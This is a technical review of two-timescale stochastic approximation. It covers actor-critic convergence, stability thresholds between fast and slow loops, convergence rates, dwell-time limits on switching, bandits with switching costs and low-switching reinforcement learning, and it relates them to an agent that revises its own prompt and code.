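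*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the critic should learn faster than the actor so that its estimates are approximately correct for the current policy. The actor's updates then approximately follow the direction in which expected reward rises most steeply. The critic still lags slightly behind the changing policy, and *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) includes a separate term for this lag in its bound on the critic's error.

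Even a critic that learns quickly can misdirect the actor, because it usually describes situations by a limited set of features, which can leave its settled estimates wrong. The survey therefore also requires the features to be rich enough to represent how the logarithm of each action's probability changes with the policy's parameters. The critic's remaining errors then don't bias the actor's updates. Slowing the actor can't make up for features that don't meet this requirement.

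Researchers still apply Borkar's theorem by checking its conditions one by one. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) expresses the actor's and the critic's updates as an average direction plus noise, then verifies the conditions. To do so, it assumes bounded features and restricts the policy's parameters to a bounded set on which the policy varies smoothly.

The roles can be reversed. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the policy fast and the value estimates slow, and proves that this version also converges to within a chosen tolerance. According to *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026), the usual version resembles policy iteration, which evaluates a policy and then improves it, while the reversed version resembles value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value estimates assuming that the action that looks best comes next.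 Either part can be the fast one, as long as it settles when the other stays fixed and the reduced equation is stable. The linear example above does not meet these conditions when its roles are swapped.

Much practical software does not meet the theorem's conditions. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) notes that in many widely used algorithms the actor's step size does not tend to zero. It proves convergence for a version in which the actor and critic learn at comparable speeds, so a vanishing ratio, though sufficient for convergence in some settings, is not always necessary.

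### Proving that the iterates stay bounded

The assumption about noise also fits reinforcement learning poorly. A robot's next observation depends on where it has just been, so the errors in successive updates are correlated. Mathematicians call such noise Markovian, after the Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one.

Boundedness is a more serious gap because Borkar's theorem assumes it, and Borkar notes that it usually needs a separate proof. In practice, estimates can grow without limit when an algorithm updates them from other estimates, uses a simplified formula for the value function, and learns about one policy from data gathered under another.

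Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved boundedness for two-timescale schemes with Markovian noise. Earlier work had proved it only for independent noise, had assumed it, or had enforced it by pushing the parameters back whenever they left a chosen region. Their central lemma bounds the fast variable by the largest value that the slow variable has reached so far:

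‖x(k)‖ ≤ K(1 + max ‖y(j)‖ over all j ≤ k)

The double bars denote the size of a vector, and K is a constant that can differ from run to run. If x becomes much larger than y, the fast equation pulls it back towards a settled response roughly proportional in size to y. Most earlier proofs compared x with the current value of y, a stronger condition that was not available in this setting.

The lemma leaves only the slow variable to bound. Mahadevan and colleagues do this by contradiction, supposing that the iterates grow without limit and dividing them by the largest size reached so far. The rescaled path then follows a limiting equation that describes how h and g behave at very large values. By assumption, y tends to zero under this equation, so the iterates would have to shrink just when they should be reaching new maximum sizes. The iterates therefore stay bounded, and convergence follows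 from the two-clock argument.

Their proof replaces the assumption of boundedness with conditions on h and g at large values, and a researcher can check these conditions for a given algorithm. Mahadevan and colleagues check them for TDC(λ), which estimates the value of one policy from data gathered under another. Its fast variable is a second set of parameters that corrects the direction of the main updates. Theirs is the first proof that this algorithm converges with probability 1 without confining its parameters artificially. They leave open whether the result covers actor-critic methods.

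They also reject Chandak, Haque and Bambos's 2025 proof of an overlapping result. That proof inferred that the iterates stay bounded because their mean square does, but a bounded mean square doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that at step n a quantity equals √n with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero, independently of the other steps. Its mean square is always 1. But because the probabilities 1/n have an infinite sum, the quantity jumps to √n at infinitely many steps, with probability 1, and so is unbounded.

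### An agent that edits text

The arithmetic agent described earlier has a prompt P as its fast variable and control logic C as its slow one. Boundedness is hard to prove in reinforcement learning but trivial here, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text. The other assumptions fit this agent much less well.

The proof requires steps that become arbitrarily small, so that the path approaches the solution of a differential equation. Text edits cannot be smaller than one character, and even a small edit can have a large effect, as when deleting the word "not" reverses an instruction. If the distance between two prompts is the number of characters that differ, some Lipschitz constant always exists for a finite set of prompts, but the steps still cannot become arbitrarily small. A sequence of edits therefore does not approach the solution of a differential equation, and neither the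 frozen equation for x nor the reduced equation for y is available.

The agent also lacks a step size. Robbins and Monro's pharmacologist hardly changes the dose after a misleading result late in the series, but an agent that accepts an edit because of a misleading test applies the whole edit. Rewriting its code less often doesn't make each rewrite smaller. An agent whose slow variable is its weights comes closer to the theorem, because training can adjust weights by ever smaller amounts, though its prompts would still change in jumps.

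Larger tests can partly replace smaller steps. Robbins and Monro allowed for running several experiments at each setting and making one adjustment based on their average. If an agent solves about 80% of problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. On 1,600 problems, the standard error is one point. The larger test makes each decision more reliable, but only if the errors average zero. If the agent tests twenty equally good prompts on 50 problems each and keeps the winner, the winner's score will be about ten points too high on average, assuming independent errors. The noise condition fails because the agent has selected for favourable errors. A fresh test of the winner would remove this bias.

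Nobody has shown that the prompt has a unique settled response. Two searches that start from different wordings, or get different suggestions from the model, may end with different prompts. This is harmless if all of them score equally well with every version of the code, since the slow loop uses only the score. Otherwise, the value of a code change depends on which prompt the search found. The settled response may also change abruptly, since a single edit to C, such as the switch to voting, can require a very different prompt.

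Finally, the theorem describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, but an agent may go through only twenty rounds of revision. With the step sizes in the table, the ratio is still 0.41 after twenty steps, so even a system that met every assumption would have had little time for its two speeds to separate.

So for such an agent, the theorem does not establish that the prompt keeps up with its settled response, that errors average out over time or that the pair converges. The case for tuning the prompt before judging the code has to rest on the nested procedure, which holds the slow variable fixed until the inner search finishes. *PACE* works roughly this way. But Konda and Tsitsiklis call the nested procedure sound on the assumption that the inner search converges for every fixed value of the slow variable, and a prompt search that stops finding improvements may have run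 out of suggestions without converging.

A weaker guarantee, that the search eventually stops, doesn't require the two loops to run at different speeds. Suppose that scores were exact and that the agent accepted a change to P or C only if it raised the score of the pair. The agent could then never return to an earlier pair, and since there are only finitely many texts below a given length, it would eventually stop changing them, though it might stop at a poor version. The order of prompt and code edits would affect how good the final version is and how much work the search takes, but not whether the search ends.

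## How far apart the two speeds must be

Borkar's theorem assumes that the ratio of the slow speed to the fast speed shrinks to zero, so it doesn't establish whether a fixed ratio, such as 1/10, is small enough. How small the ratio must be depends on the system. If it is too large, the two loops can be unstable together even if each meets the theorem's stability conditions.

### Two sound loops that are unstable together

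Take two linear equations without noise:

dx/dt = y − x

dy/dt = ε(2y − 3x)

Time is measured on the fast timescale, so x moves at its natural speed and ε slows y down. With y held fixed, x settles at x\*(y) = y. Substituting this into the slow equation gives dy/dt = −εy, so y returns to zero after any disturbance, and both loops appear stable.

The coefficients for the whole pair form a matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (−3ε, 2ε). A system of two linear equations is stable if the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal) is negative and its determinant is positive. The trace is 2ε − 1 and the determinant is ε, so the pair is stable only when ε is below 1/2. Deviations shrink if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and grow if any real part is positive. If the eigenvalues have imaginary parts, the system oscillates.

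| ε | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± 0.87i | Growing oscillation |
| 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.62i | Shrinking oscillation |
| 0.1 | −0.155 and −0.645 | Return without oscillation |
| 0.01 | −0.0103 and −0.970 | Return without oscillation |

At ε = 1, the deviation grows by a factor of nearly 38 with each full oscillation. At ε = 0.01, the eigenvalues are close to −0.01 and −1, the values predicted by treating the fast loop as settled.

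Delay causes the instability. The term 2y pushes y away from zero, and −3x pulls it back, but the pull is strong enough only if x has followed y. If x lags too far behind, y moves a long way before the correction arrives, and then overshoots.

For two variables, let p be the rate at which x settles when y is held fixed, and s the rate at which y would grow if x were held fixed, before ε slows it. If both loops pass the separate checks, the pair is stable when ε is below p/s, which is 1/2 here. If s is zero or negative, such a pair is stable at every speed ratio.

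This formula does not extend to larger systems. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2024) gives an example with two fast and two slow variables. Each pair is stable when the other is held fixed, and the slow pair is also stable once the fast pair has settled. Yet at equal speeds the full system has eigenvalues of 1.28 ± 4.24i, so deviations grow. The system becomes stable if the slow pair runs at less than about 0.07 times its original speed.

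### What a wide gap costs

A small enough ratio between the two speeds makes such systems stable, but in a noisy process a very small ratio can slow convergence. Researchers usually measure convergence by the mean squared error after k steps. The benchmark for stochastic approximation is an error proportional to 1/k, the same as for the average of k independent measurements. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps at that rate, and 1,000 times as many at a rate of k^(−2/3).

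For linear systems, Konda and Tsitsiklis found that each variable's mean squared error eventually becomes proportional to its own step size. If the fast variable x uses steps a(k) = k^−0.6 and the slow variable y uses steps b(k) = 1/k, then after a million steps a(k) is about 250 times b(k). This makes x much less precise than y, but the mean squared error in y still falls as 1/k. In the limit, y is as accurate as if x had solved its own noisy equation exactly at every step. The imprecision in x often matters little because y is usually the quantity of interest.

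Konda and Tsitsiklis also compared the two-speed method with a one-speed method for linear systems, using the best possible multipliers on each method's updates. Both methods had the same limiting error in y, so separating the speeds does not make the slow variable less accurate in the long run. Separation can also be useful where stability does not require it. In Polyak–Ruppert averaging, x searches with fairly large steps and y is the running mean of x's past values. The search would converge without y, but y has the lowest possible limiting variance.

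These results describe the long run. Early on, large steps in the fast update can make x oscillate, while a large ratio delays the limiting behaviour. Konda and Tsitsiklis offer only loose guidelines for balancing these two effects.

Nonlinear systems are harder to analyse. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Convergence and Finite-Time Performance* (Doan, 2020) proved a convergence rate of k^−2/3 for the standard algorithm. The proof assumes that h and g are Lipschitz and that the pull on each variable towards its target grows at least in proportion to the variable's distance from that target. For the slow variable, the second condition has to hold only when x has settled.

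The exponent 2/3 balances two errors. Let a(k) = k^−q and b(k) = 1/k, with q between 1/2 and 1. Noise in the fast updates leaves an error of order k^−q in x. Each noisy step of y also shifts the target x\*(y), and Doan's bound on the resulting error is of order k^−2(1−q). Raising q reduces the first error but loosens the bound on the second, because the gap between the speeds narrows and x has less time to follow its target. The two are of the same order when q = 2/3.

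That allowance for the moving target is too pessimistic. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, traces the rate of k^−2/3 to the way Doan's proof handles noise in the slow updates. In effect, the proof treats every random shift of the target as a move away from x, although many of these shifts cancel. Chandak instead splits y into two parts, y = z + U, where U is a running average of the noise:

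U(k+1) = (1 − b(k))U(k) + b(k) × (new noise)

The variance of U falls as 1/k, and no new noise enters z directly. The split is used only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change. Under contraction assumptions similar to Doan's, the error falls at least as fast as k^−q for any q between 1/2 and 1, so the rate can be as close to 1/k as one likes.

When q is close to 1, however, the ratio b(k)/a(k) hardly shrinks. At q = 0.9 it is still 0.25 after a million steps. Doan's four-variable example needs a ratio below about 0.07, which would take more than 300 billion steps at q = 0.9 but only about 2,800 at q = 2/3. A schedule with a better long-run rate can therefore be useless in a run of realistic length.

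### Why curvature matters

Chandak left open whether the error in y can fall as 1/k for every q in a nonlinear system, as it does in a linear one. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that the answer depends on how the slow update responds to errors in the fast variable.

Let X = x − x\*(y) be the fast variable's deviation from its settled response. Its typical size is k^(−q/2), the square root of its mean squared error. If the slow update contains a term proportional to X, positive and negative errors push y in opposite directions and average out, but if it contains |X|, all errors push y the same way. This creates a bias of order k^(−q/2), which contributes k^(−q) to the mean squared error of y.

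Sarkar and Aggarwal cover the cases in between with a term whose size is at most a constant times |X|^(1+ρ), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. In a simplified model of the system near its target, they prove that

mean squared error of y ≤ C(k^−1 + k^(−q(1+ρ)))

for some constant C. A kink such as |X| has ρ = 0, and a smooth curve such as X² has ρ = 1. With q = 0.6, the error falls as k^−0.6 for the kink, k^−0.9 for ρ = 1/2 and 1/k for the smooth curve. The slow variable is therefore certain to reach 1/k when q(1+ρ) is at least 1, which a smooth curve satisfies for every q above 1/2. For a kink, the rate gets worse as the gap widens.

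The bound reflects a limit of the standard update. Sarkar and Aggarwal construct a one-variable example with Gaussian noise in which the error falls no faster than the bound. The error falls faster with some nonlinear terms, for instance when positive and negative errors have exactly opposite effects.

They also propose a remedy, a third process that runs at a speed between the other two. It keeps a running average M of the nonlinear push on y, and the slow update subtracts M. This restores the rate of 1/k for every ρ, but only in the simplified model, where the algorithm can observe the nonlinear push separately. In an ordinary system, the push is part of g(x, y) − g(x\*(y), y), which the algorithm can't calculate because x\*(y) is unknown.

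### Keeping the ratio fixed

Another way to reach 1/k is to stop the ratio b(k)/a(k) from shrinking. Doan's 2024 algorithm does this, and it also moves x along a running average of its noisy directions rather than along the latest one. It updates y the same way. All the step sizes are proportional to 1/k, and b(k)/a(k) stays fixed below some threshold. The mean squared error then falls as 1/k, even if x\*(y) is not smooth. In a small simulation of policy evaluation, the averaged method converged slightly faster than two existing ones. Chandak later proved the same rate for the original algorithm, without the averaging, again with both step sizes proportional to 1/k and their ratio below a constant.

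In practice, these theorems give little help in choosing the ratio. Doan's 2024 theorem requires

b/a ≤ μ_F μ_G / (32L²(1 + L)⁴)

where μ_F measures the strength of the pull on x, μ_G measures the pull on y once x has settled, and L is a common Lipschitz constant. In the example that opened this section, both pulls have strength 1 and L is 3, so the limit is 1/73,728. Without noise and averaging, that pair is stable at any ratio below 1/2. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and in most applications the constants are unknown anyway. An agent that edits text has no step sizes to compare, so its developers can find a workable interval between structural changes only by experiment.

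If the ratio shrinks to zero, there is no need to know the threshold. Chandak counts this as an advantage and describes the step sizes as independent of the system's parameters. The ratio is independent of them, but the slow steps are not entirely so. If b(k) = c/k, Chandak's theorem requires c to be at least 2/(1 − μ), where μ < 1 measures how strongly the settled slow loop contracts towards its target. A condition of this kind is needed because an initial deviation in y shrinks roughly as k^−cm, where m is the strength of the pull on y. With c = 1 and m = 0.1, about a quarter of the initial deviation remains after a million steps, however quickly x settles.

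All these schedules shrink the steps to zero, which is unsuitable for a system that has to keep following a changing environment. *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, 2024) studies constant steps in linear systems with Markovian noise. With constant steps, the two variables keep fluctuating, but their joint distribution converges to a fixed one. Each variable's variance is at most proportional to its own step size, but the bias in both depends on both steps. A smaller slow step therefore makes y less variable without removing the bias caused by the fast step.

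Kwon and colleagues reduce the variance by averaging the later values. They reduce the bias by extrapolation, which combines results from different step sizes so that the largest part of the bias cancels. After t steps, the mean squared error is then at most of order a⁴ + 1/t, where a is the fast step. Their analysis also allows the two speeds to be further apart than some earlier analyses did, which required the slow step to be much larger than the square of the fast one.

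### The case against strong separation

In bilevel optimisation, letting the ratio of the step sizes shrink to zero can waste a lot of data. In *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems*, Chen, Sun and Yin (2021) studied ALSET, which alternates between noisy gradient steps on the inner and outer variables. Both step sizes shrink at the same rate, and the method takes a fixed number of inner steps, possibly just one, for each outer step.

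Chen and colleagues count the samples each method needs to reach a point where the outer objective is flat to within a tolerance δ. ALSET needs on the order of δ^−2, the same as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a single-level problem. An earlier method with a vanishing ratio needs δ^−2.5, and a version of the nested procedure needs δ^−3 for the inner problem. Ignoring constants, these are 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million samples when δ = 0.01.

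The saving depends on the shape of the inner problem. Chen and colleagues assume that the inner objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere and so has a single minimum. They also assume that its second derivatives change gradually. Together, these assumptions make the settled response x\*(y) smooth as well as Lipschitz. A small random step of size b in y then shifts x\*(y) by an amount proportional to the step, plus a remainder of order b². The proportional shifts average out, and only the much smaller remainders accumulate. The inner variable can therefore keep up without an ever-widening gap between the two speeds.

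The outer step also has to account for the inner variable's response. ALSET corrects the step's direction for how x\*(y) changes with y, using second derivatives of the inner objective. Without such a correction, the outer step could go in the wrong direction even if the inner loop had fully converged.

Chen and colleagues apply the same analysis to actor-critic learning. Under certain regularity conditions and with independent samples, the method again needs on the order of δ^−2 samples instead of δ^−2.5. *A Single-Timescale Analysis For Stochastic Approximation With Multiple Coupled Sequences* (Shen and Chen, 2022) extends the single-timescale approach to coupled stochastic approximation. According to Chandak, this line of work reached the 1/k rate by assuming that the settled response is smooth. Chandak's own proof does not need that assumption.

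These results are strong evidence that the ratio between the two step sizes need not vanish, but they do not show that the two loops can run at the same speed. In this literature, "single-timescale" means that both step sizes shrink at the same rate, so one can still remain a hundred times as large as the other.

### Games that need a finite gap

The distinction matters in gradient descent-ascent, a method for two-player games in which one player adjusts y to reduce a function f and the other adjusts x to increase it. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, give an example that is unstable at equal speeds and becomes stable once the maximising player learns more than twice as fast. Their game has four variables and splits into two separate pairs. The pair that causes the instability is, up to a scaling factor,

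f(x, y) = −½y² − xy − ¼x²

For fixed y, the best reply is x\*(y) = −2y. Substituting this into f gives ½y², so the minimising player's best choice is y = 0. But if x stays at zero, f is −½y², and the minimising player can reduce it by moving y away from zero in either direction. Such a move raises f only once the other player responds. If that response comes too late, y grows without bound, as in the opening example, and the threshold for ε is again 1/2.

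The inner problem here has the strong curvature and smooth settled response that Chen and colleagues rely on, yet equal speeds still fail. Those two properties can justify keeping the two step sizes in a fixed ratio as they shrink, but not in any ratio we choose.

Fiez and Ratliff prove that a finite threshold exists in general. A strict local minmax equilibrium is a point that is locally best for the minimising player given that the other player will respond. Under mild regularity conditions, a point where both gradients are zero is stable at every sufficiently large speed advantage for the maximising player if and only if it is such an equilibrium. Other points that attract the algorithm at equal speeds become unstable beyond some finite advantage, so a wide enough gap also helps the algorithm avoid points that solve neither player's problem. Calculating the thresholds requires the second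 derivatives of f at the point, which the players don't know in advance.

Some games are stable without a gap between the two speeds. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by a small move while the other stays still, and Fiez and Ratliff show that such a point is stable at every ratio of the speeds. They also study generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Under common assumptions about these networks, and with a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, the equilibrium is again stable at every ratio. In experiments on two image datasets, making the discriminator faster still improved training, by an amount that depended on the strength of the penalty.

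The results for and against separation therefore make different assumptions about the slow loop. Chandak notes that the two loops can be analysed as one process on a single timescale if the slow loop contracts towards a target for every fixed value of the fast variable and the coupling between the loops is not too strong. Descent-ascent on a function that is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other is one example. If the slow loop contracts only once the fast loop has settled, the ratio may have to stay below a finite threshold, as in the example of Fiez and Ratliff. Under Chandak's assumptions, a fixed ratio below that threshold is enough for the rate of 1/k. There is a reason to let the ratio vanish only when the threshold is unknown, and convergence is then slower if the slow update has a kink.

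## Limits on how often structure can change

The convergence results for slow loops assume small steps, but many structural changes are jumps, which do not get smaller when they happen less often. The relevant limits are therefore on the number of jumps and the time between them.

### Stable structures that are unstable together

A switched system has several sets of equations and follows one set at a time. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, start from a fact well known to control engineers: even if every set is stable by itself, switching among them can make the state grow without limit. Take a state made up of two quantities, v and w, and two structures:

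A: dv/dt = −v/4 + w, dw/dt = −4v − w/4

B: dv/dt = −v/4 + 4w, dw/dt = −v − w/4

Under either structure, the state spirals towards zero, and its swings shrink by 22% per unit of time. But w swings twice as far as v under A, and only half as far as v under B.

The system starts under A with v = 1 and w = 0. After 0.785 time units, a quarter-turn of the spiral, v is zero and w is −1.64. If the system switches to B at that moment, the next quarter-turn takes w to zero and v to −2.70. If it keeps switching every quarter-turn, its distance from zero grows by 64% each time and after ten is about 144 times the original. The distance grows because each structure stretches the state before damping it, and the system switches before the damping can offset the stretching.

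### Average dwell time

The remedy is to stay longer in each structure. To work out how long, engineers use an error energy E, which is zero when the state is at its target and positive otherwise. Each structure has its own formula for E, 4v² + w² for A and v² + 4w² for B. While a structure is active, its E decays at a rate of 0.5. For the same state, the two formulas differ by a factor of at most 4, so a switch multiplies E by at most 4.

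In general, suppose that E decays at rate λ within a structure and that each switch multiplies it by at most μ. After a time t with N switches,

E(t) ≤ μ^N e^(−λt) E(0)

Hespanha and Morse allow at most N₀ + t/τ switches in any interval of length t. They call τ the average dwell time and N₀ the chatter bound. Substituting this limit for N gives

E(t) ≤ μ^N₀ e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t) E(0)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if τ > ln(μ)/λ. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5, the average time between switches must exceed 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 time units. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. It is fairly tight in this example, because the state still grows by 11% per switch when switches occur every 2.36 time units (three quarter-turns).

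Hespanha and Morse base their proof on the same two inequalities. They show that a long enough average dwell time exists for any closed and bounded family of linear systems that all decay at some minimum rate, whatever the chatter bound. The chatter bound permits bursts, but five switches in quick succession can multiply the energy by 4⁵ = 1,024, and the system then needs about 14 time units without a switch to bring it back down.

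A fixed minimum dwell time would prevent bursts of switching, but it would also force the system to keep a bad controller until that time had passed. In a nonlinear system, the state can become infinite before then. Hespanha and Morse therefore study a rule that switches only when the current controller has performed clearly worse than another. Each of the m candidate controllers has a score, which is the sum of its squared errors, with older errors discounted at rate q. The system switches when the current controller's score is more than 1 + h times the lowest score. This gives an average dwell time of ln(1 + h)/(qm), plus an allowance for bursts. With four candidates, h = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the average dwell time is about 5 time units.

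All these structures share one resting point, whereas an agent's best prompt depends on its code. A code change can therefore open a gap between the current prompt and the best one even if there was none before. Suppose that each change multiplies the existing gap by up to μ and also adds an amount d. If changes come at intervals of T, the gap just before each change settles at no more than

G = d e^(−λT)/(1 − μe^(−λT))

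With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 again, G is about 2d for T = 3 and about d/12 for T = 5.5. An interval just above the minimum keeps the gap bounded, but the agent then judges each new structure with a badly fitted prompt. These numbers also depend on the gap closing at a steady rate, which nobody has established for prompt revision.

### The best interval when changes are expensive

A system that switches slowly enough to be stable may still switch too often if each change is expensive. Suppose that a change costs K and restores the system to its best performance. The system then begins to lose performance, perhaps because its environment drifts, and its loss per unit of time grows at rate r. After s time units the system is losing rs per unit of time, so over an interval of length T it loses rT²/2 in total. Adding the cost of the change and dividing by T gives the average cost per unit of time:

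K/T + rT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The derivative, −K/T² + r/2, is zero at

T = √(2K/r)

With K = 200 and r = 1, the best interval is 20 time units. The average loss is then 20, half from changes and half from reduced performance. A rough estimate of K is enough, because an error of a factor of four only halves or doubles the interval, to 10 or 40, which raises the average loss by 25%, to 25. Inventory managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

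The formula assumes that K and r are constant and that the system runs for many intervals. Its strongest assumption is that every change removes the whole accumulated loss. Suppose instead that a change works with probability φ, independently of the others, and otherwise costs K and achieves nothing. The average cost becomes

K/T + rT(1/φ − ½)

If half the changes work, the system has to try more often, so the best interval between attempts falls from 20 to about 11.5. The average loss rises from 20 to about 35.

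Even this version assumes that a failed change does no harm, but a faulty code edit can make an agent worse. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by choosing the number and timing of policy updates together. It weighs the value gained over time against the probability that each new policy performs worse than the one it replaces.

If nothing drifts, r is zero, and by the formula the structure should never change. An agent that works on a fixed set of tasks may still have reason to change, because a better structure might exist. It then has to find out which one is better, and trying one may itself require a resource-intensive switch.

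### Learning which structure is best

Learning theorists study this as a bandit problem. In each of T rounds (T now counts rounds), a learner chooses one of k options, called arms, and observes only the loss from that choice. An arm could be one version of an agent's code. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total it would have had by keeping the best single arm throughout. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best arm or falls below it.

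*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) adds a penalty of 1 each time the learner switches arms. An adversary who knows the learner's algorithm, but not its random choices, fixes all the losses in advance, each between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of arms, the penalty raises the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee over T rounds from order √T to order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants as well.

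A learner can achieve regret of about T^(2/3) by playing one arm throughout each block of B rounds. There are T/B blocks, so switching adds at most T/B to the regret. The loss in one block can be as large as B, so an ordinary bandit algorithm applied to the blocks has regret of about B√(T/B) = √(TB). Both amounts equal T^(2/3) when B = T^(1/3). As in the interval formula, the best block length balances the loss from changing against the loss from waiting.

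Dekel and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better by constructing a hard sequence of losses. All arms share a level that rises and falls at random, and one arm is always better by a small amount g. A low loss may therefore come from the better arm or from a drop in the shared level. Each round's level is tied to that of an earlier round, at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because a learner could average out independent fluctuations by playing each arm for a long stretch. With the levels tied this way, the learner finds out nothing about which arm is better by staying with one arm, and only a little from each switch.

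Ignoring logarithms, the learner needs about 1/g² switches to identify the better arm, and it loses about gT if it fails to do so. The adversary chooses g = T^(−1/3), which makes both amounts T^(2/3). With a million rounds, g is 0.01, so the learner either incurs the penalty for about 10,000 switches or loses about 10,000 by playing the wrong arm.

Dekel and colleagues also show that with a penalty of c per switch, regret grows as c^(1/3), so multiplying c by eight only doubles the regret. A learner that aims for √T regret and ignores the switching penalty may have to switch in nearly every round.

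*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the remaining logarithmic factor. The lowest possible regret is proportional to k^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/k), as long as that is below T. Playing one arm throughout each block therefore gives slightly more regret than necessary. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random times, and gives the most weight to losses observed just before and after a switch, because the shared level has had the least time to change between them.

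The difficulty comes from seeing only one arm's loss in each round. If the learner sees every arm's loss after each round, regret of order √T is possible even with switching costs. An agent that can run its old and new code on the same test problems is closer to this easier case, although this requires extra runs.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) calculate such comparisons in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*. Their system chooses among N controllers for a machine with known equations. After each step, it works out the effect of the disturbance that just occurred and calculates the loss every other controller would have incurred under the same conditions. Controllers with lower total losses become more likely to run, and the sampling method keeps the current controller whenever the updated probabilities allow. Regret is at most of order √(T log N), compared with order T^(2/3)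 for earlier methods that used only the loss actually incurred.

Their algorithm also enforces a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time, because limiting only the total number of switches could still allow several close together. After t steps under one controller, an initial deviation is at most κρ^t times its original size, apart from the effect of disturbances. The state stays bounded if the dwell time exceeds ln(κ)/ln(1/ρ). With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, this threshold is two steps, so the algorithm waits at least three. Nakamura and colleagues assume that every candidate controller is stable by itself and that the system can reconstruct each disturbance, so the guarantee does not cover untested code.

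### When conditions hold still

The learner needs to switch arms much less often if each arm's results come from a fixed distribution. Old results are then as informative as new ones, so the learner can test one arm for a long stretch, then the next, and compare their averages. In the adversarial problem, this comparison fails because the shared level may have moved between the two tests.

*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies the stationary case with clinical trials in mind. A trial compares two treatments on batches of patients, and doctors can change the plan only between batches. In each batch except the last, the method gives both treatments equally often, unless a statistical test has already found one to be better, in which case it uses only that one. In the last batch, it uses only the treatment with the better average so far.

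The batches should grow quickly. If two treatments are still statistically indistinguishable after t patients, they probably differ by no more than about 1/√t. If the next batch runs until patient t′, the loss from using the worse treatment is at most about t′/√t. The loss in the first batch, of size a, can be about a. For every batch to have the same loss, each later batch should end at t′ = a√t, where t is the end of the previous one. With three batches and a million patients, the batches end at about 2,700, 139,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

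With M batches, regret is then of order T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), which approaches √T as M grows:

| Batches | Exponent of T | Regret for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The number of batches needed to reach the √T rate grows only as log log T, which is about 4 for a million patients with base-2 logarithms. Perchet and colleagues note that the method needs at most one switch of treatment per batch, since the first half of a batch can receive one treatment and the second half the other.

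In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extend this result to any number of arms and prove that about log log T batches are also necessary. Choosing each batch's length based on the outcomes of earlier batches barely helps. So for an agent in stationary conditions, a schedule fixed in advance can do nearly as well as an adaptive one, provided the intervals between changes lengthen quickly.

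These results concern the worst case, in which the difference between arms is as hard to detect as possible. If the difference is fixed, a learner that updates after every round can keep its regret to about log T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that about log T batches are enough to match that rate to within a constant factor, and Gao and colleagues show that at least about log T/log log T batches are needed.

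An agent's conditions usually fall between the stationary and adversarial cases. Its users and tools change, so old test results lose some of their value, but nobody designs the changes to hide which version of its code is better. The adversarial bound is therefore probably too pessimistic, and the stationary one too optimistic. Regret also compares the agent only with the best single structure. If the best structure changes over time, an agent can have low regret and still perform much worse than one that follows those changes.

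### Reinforcement learning with few policy changes

A learner that has to choose a sequence of actions can also learn with few policy changes. In *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019) point out that a hospital may need separate approval for every new treatment policy. Their algorithm keeps two estimates of the value of each action. It updates the first after every episode (a complete sequence of actions). It chooses actions from the second, a copy of the first that it refreshes only occasionally, so its behaviour rarely changes even though it keeps learning.

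The schedule depends on how often the learner has taken an action in a given situation. The algorithm refreshes the copy at every early occurrence, and after that only when the count has grown by a fixed percentage. For ten-step episodes, the theorem uses about 0.45%. In a million occurrences, the algorithm would refresh the copy about 1,000 times early on and about 1,500 times afterwards, or about once every 400 occurrences.

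Regret stays of the same order as for the version that updates its behaviour after every episode, while the number of policy changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Bai and colleagues count a separate change for each situation in which the policy's choice differs. They also prove that regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes only if the number of changes is at least of the order of episode length × situations × actions, because too few changes would leave some actions untried.

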